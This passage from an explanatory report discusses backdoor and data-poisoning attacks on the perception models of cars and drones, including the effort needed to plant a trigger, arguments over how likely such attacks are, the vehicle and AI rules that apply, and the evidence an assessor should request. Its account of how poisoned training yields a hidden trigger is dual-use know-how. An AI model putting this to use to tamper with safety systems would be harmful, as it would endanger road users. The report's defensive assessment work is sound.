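A tester can't work out from past driving how often someone will place the trigger. Rates are still useful for describing what happens once the trigger appears. A tester can measure how often the detector then fails, how often another part of the vehicle corrects the error, and how fast the car is travelling if nothing corrects it.

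### How likely is an attack?

People who take the threat seriously point out that a trigger such as a sticker or a T-shirt costs almost nothing and works on every vehicle running the same model. The backdoor can stay unnoticed for years, and the resulting crash may look like an ordinary perception error. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues add that the industry has relatively mature practices for detecting and stopping older attacks, such as satellite-navigation spoofing, but that the shift to camera-based driving creates new weaknesses throughout the system.

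Building a backdoor doesn't take much computing. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, measured the effort on a small road-sign classifier, using an ordinary desktop computer with a gaming graphics card. Training with the attack took about 17 minutes, and accuracy fell from 94% on the original data to 6% on the poisoned data. But they poisoned half the training set, and their measures of effort (time, hardware and the number of steps) don't cover how hard it would be to get access to half of a carmaker's data.

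Sceptics argue that attackers have easier options that don't require that access. Someone who wants to cause a crash at a junction can cover or steal the stop sign, which requires no knowledge of AI and endangers human drivers as well. Someone who wants to bring down a drone can jam its radio or satellite signals. An evasion attack doesn't involve tampering with the training process. The 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed mostly concern spoofed signals and altered inputs, although that partly reflects what researchers find convenient to test.

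Breier and Hou offer a way to settle such arguments case by case. They treat a harder attack as irrelevant if an easier one can cause at least as much damage and is no more demanding on any of the five factors. Stealing a sign might score 1 point, for an easy window of opportunity, compared with 14 for the tampered sign reader. The backdoor is therefore irrelevant if the attacker only wants to cause a collision at one junction.

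The comparison changes if the attacker wants something that stealing a sign cannot achieve. A car with a good map may stop even where the sign is missing, and removing a sign will not make a car overlook a pedestrian. An evasion patch might, but such attacks mostly failed in the NDSS tests on commercial cars. Jamming is also less effective against a drone that uses its camera to fly without satellite signals. A backdoor therefore makes most sense for an attacker who already has access to the training, such as a dishonest supplier or a state, and who wants a hidden capability against many vehicles. For a vandal or a lone criminal, it is probably the least practical of these options.

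Incidents do little to resolve the disagreement. As of December 2026, no public report appears to confirm a planted backdoor in the perception model of a car or drone in service. The closest documented case is the 2024 attack on the Ultralytics package, but investigators found no sign of a tampered model.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare. Khan and colleagues cite 617 crashes of automated vehicles reported to US regulators between July 2021 and May 2024, but a crash report would not normally reveal whether a backdoor was involved.

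### What the rules require of carmakers

The main binding text is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) from UNECE, the UN body that writes international vehicle rules. In countries that apply it, a manufacturer needs a certified cybersecurity management system before it can get approval for a new type of vehicle. The manufacturer must also carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, manage the risks from its suppliers, test its security measures and report to the approval authority at least once a year. The vehicle must support forensic analysis of attempted or successful attacks.

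The regulation's annex of threats does not name data poisoning or machine learning. Several of its entries fit anyway:

- A backdoored sign reader could count as software "engineered to enable an attack".
- An entry on software that someone manipulated before an otherwise sound update would cover weights tampered with at the factory.
- An entry on staff who abuse their access to a company's servers could cover an employee who alters labels there.

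Objects planted at the roadside fit none of these well. They would come under the general duty to consider "any other relevant risk", so whether they are assessed depends on the manufacturer and the approval authority thinking of them.

Only vehicle manufacturers can obtain this approval, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating* from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency. They must identify the risks in their supply chain and pass security requirements on to the relevant suppliers, for example through contracts. The maker of a sealed camera module therefore has no approval of its own to show, and the carmaker must get the evidence from that supplier. A proposed amendment from May 2026, listed by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, covers connected equipment but not training data.

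UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, relies on Regulation 155 for cybersecurity. In January 2026, UNECE's working party on automated vehicles approved a draft of a broader regulation on automated driving and sent it on for a vote in June. The draft requires a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. An approval authority could use this requirement to ask how the developer knows its training data is sound.

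ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is voluntary and deals with safety more than security. Its scope is limited to inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI. The table of related AI safety publications in its official preview omits ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles. A developer who follows only ISO/PAS 8800 might never consider a deliberate attack.

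*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) usefully lists properties a dataset should have, such as integrity, traceability and completeness. But ordinary checks of these properties can miss poisoning. In one of the paper's examples, a dataset passes if it has at least 10,000 images, all annotated. A set of 11,000 annotated images would pass even if 50 of the labels were deliberately false.

### The EU AI Act and aviation

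Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the clearest legal text on the subject. It requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, and inputs designed to cause errors.

Article 15 does not apply directly to most cars and drones, because the Act exempts products covered by the EU's existing vehicle and aviation laws from most of its requirements. When the European Commission writes new technical rules on AI safety components under those laws, it must take Article 15 into account. Until then, a carmaker has no direct duty under Article 15 for its perception model. The Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it does not protect the buyer of a military drone.

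The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has moved towards its own rules. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA asks applicants to identify and address the security threats that AI introduces. The guidance applies to systems that assist people or work alongside them, so it doesn't fully cover a drone that lands unsupervised. In November 2025, EASA published its first formal proposal on trustworthy AI in aviation. Many small drones need no individual certification in the EU, so their buyers may have to ask for evidence that these threats have been addressed.

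Airspace rules do not make up for this. Rout and Kumar note that drone makers typically preload permanent no-fly zones, but that authorities have few ways to enforce temporary ones. If a backdoor sent a drone towards a crowd, the police might not be able to stop it remotely.

### US guidance and import limits

The United States does not apply Regulation 155, and carmakers there certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. In May 2025, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies abroad published nonbinding guidance on securing AI data. It recommends recording where data came from, using hashes and digital signatures to detect changes, and checking for poisoned data.

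The binding US measures concern where products come from. A Commerce Department rule of January 2025 restricts software from companies with sufficient ties to China or Russia in connected passenger vehicles, starting with model year 2027. It covers software for external communication and automated driving, but not driver assistance that requires the driver's constant attention. A similar ban on communication hardware starts with model year 2030. The rule exempts open-source software unless a company has modified it for its own use without sharing the result. It is less clear how that exemption applies to published model weights, which nobody can read like source code.

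In December 2025, the Federal Communications Commission added foreign-made drones and critical drone components to its list of security risks. New drone models on the list cannot get the radio approval they need for sale in the US. The restriction applies to all foreign countries, though the commission exempted some products in January 2026. Models that were already approved can still be sold and used.

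Restricting a supplier's country can remove one serious danger, that a foreign government forces a company to tamper with its weights or updates. It also makes it easier to sue a supplier or inspect its records. But it would do little in the three worked cases:

- The planted objects are on domestic streets, and a domestic fleet films them.
- A domestic supplier can fine-tune a tampered model that it downloaded from a public site.
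- A domestic drone maker can train on a public dataset to which anyone in the world can contribute.

An assessor can use a model's country of origin as one input to the rating, mainly for expertise and window of opportunity, but it is not evidence of what the weights contain. Labelling work often crosses borders, and an intruder can tamper with a trusted company's files, as happened to Ultralytics. A foreign model may also have no backdoor.

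### What an assessor should ask for

ISO/SAE 21434 also recommends a cybersecurity case, an argument that the product is secure, backed by documents from its development, as *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) explains. For a perception model, an assessor could ask for the following:

| Subject | Useful evidence | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Threat analysis | The points for each factor, the reasons for them, and the findings that would reopen the rating | A risk value alone |
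| Training data | The source and date of each frame, who or what labelled it, and which models trained on it | The name of the dataset |
| Parent models | Hashes and suppliers of all pretrained, labelling and teacher models | "Trained in-house" |
| Training by a contractor | An independent repeat of the training, with an agreed tolerance for differences | The contractor's own logs |
| Backdoor scan | Results for the exact file in the vehicle, the types of trigger covered, and the scanner's error rates | "No backdoor found" |
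| Trigger tests | Whole approaches with real objects, at working distances or heights | Accuracy on clean images |
| Forced-error tests | The vehicle's movement when engineers delete or change the detector's output | A list of the other sensors |
| Incident data | Raw sensor readings and the hash of the model in use | Compressed video |
| Recovery | The time needed to find every affected vehicle, and an older model that does not share the suspect data | The ability to send updates |

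The forced-error tests deserve priority because they do not depend on guessing the trigger. An engineer can remove a pedestrian from the detector's output, in simulation or on a closed track, and check whether the car still stops. The result applies equally to a backdoor, an evasion attack and an ordinary mistake. To represent a backdoor that affects several sensors, the engineer has to remove the pedestrian from all their outputs at once.

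Breier and Hou distinguish test results that the assessor can review from a summary of someone else's evaluation. They require reviewable results where an attack could cause major or severe harm and spread beyond one vehicle, as most backdoors in a fleet's shared model could. A description of the defences earns no credit under their method, because it shows that protection exists but not how well it works. If a supplier will provide only a description, the assessor should rate the module as though it had no resistance to tampering.
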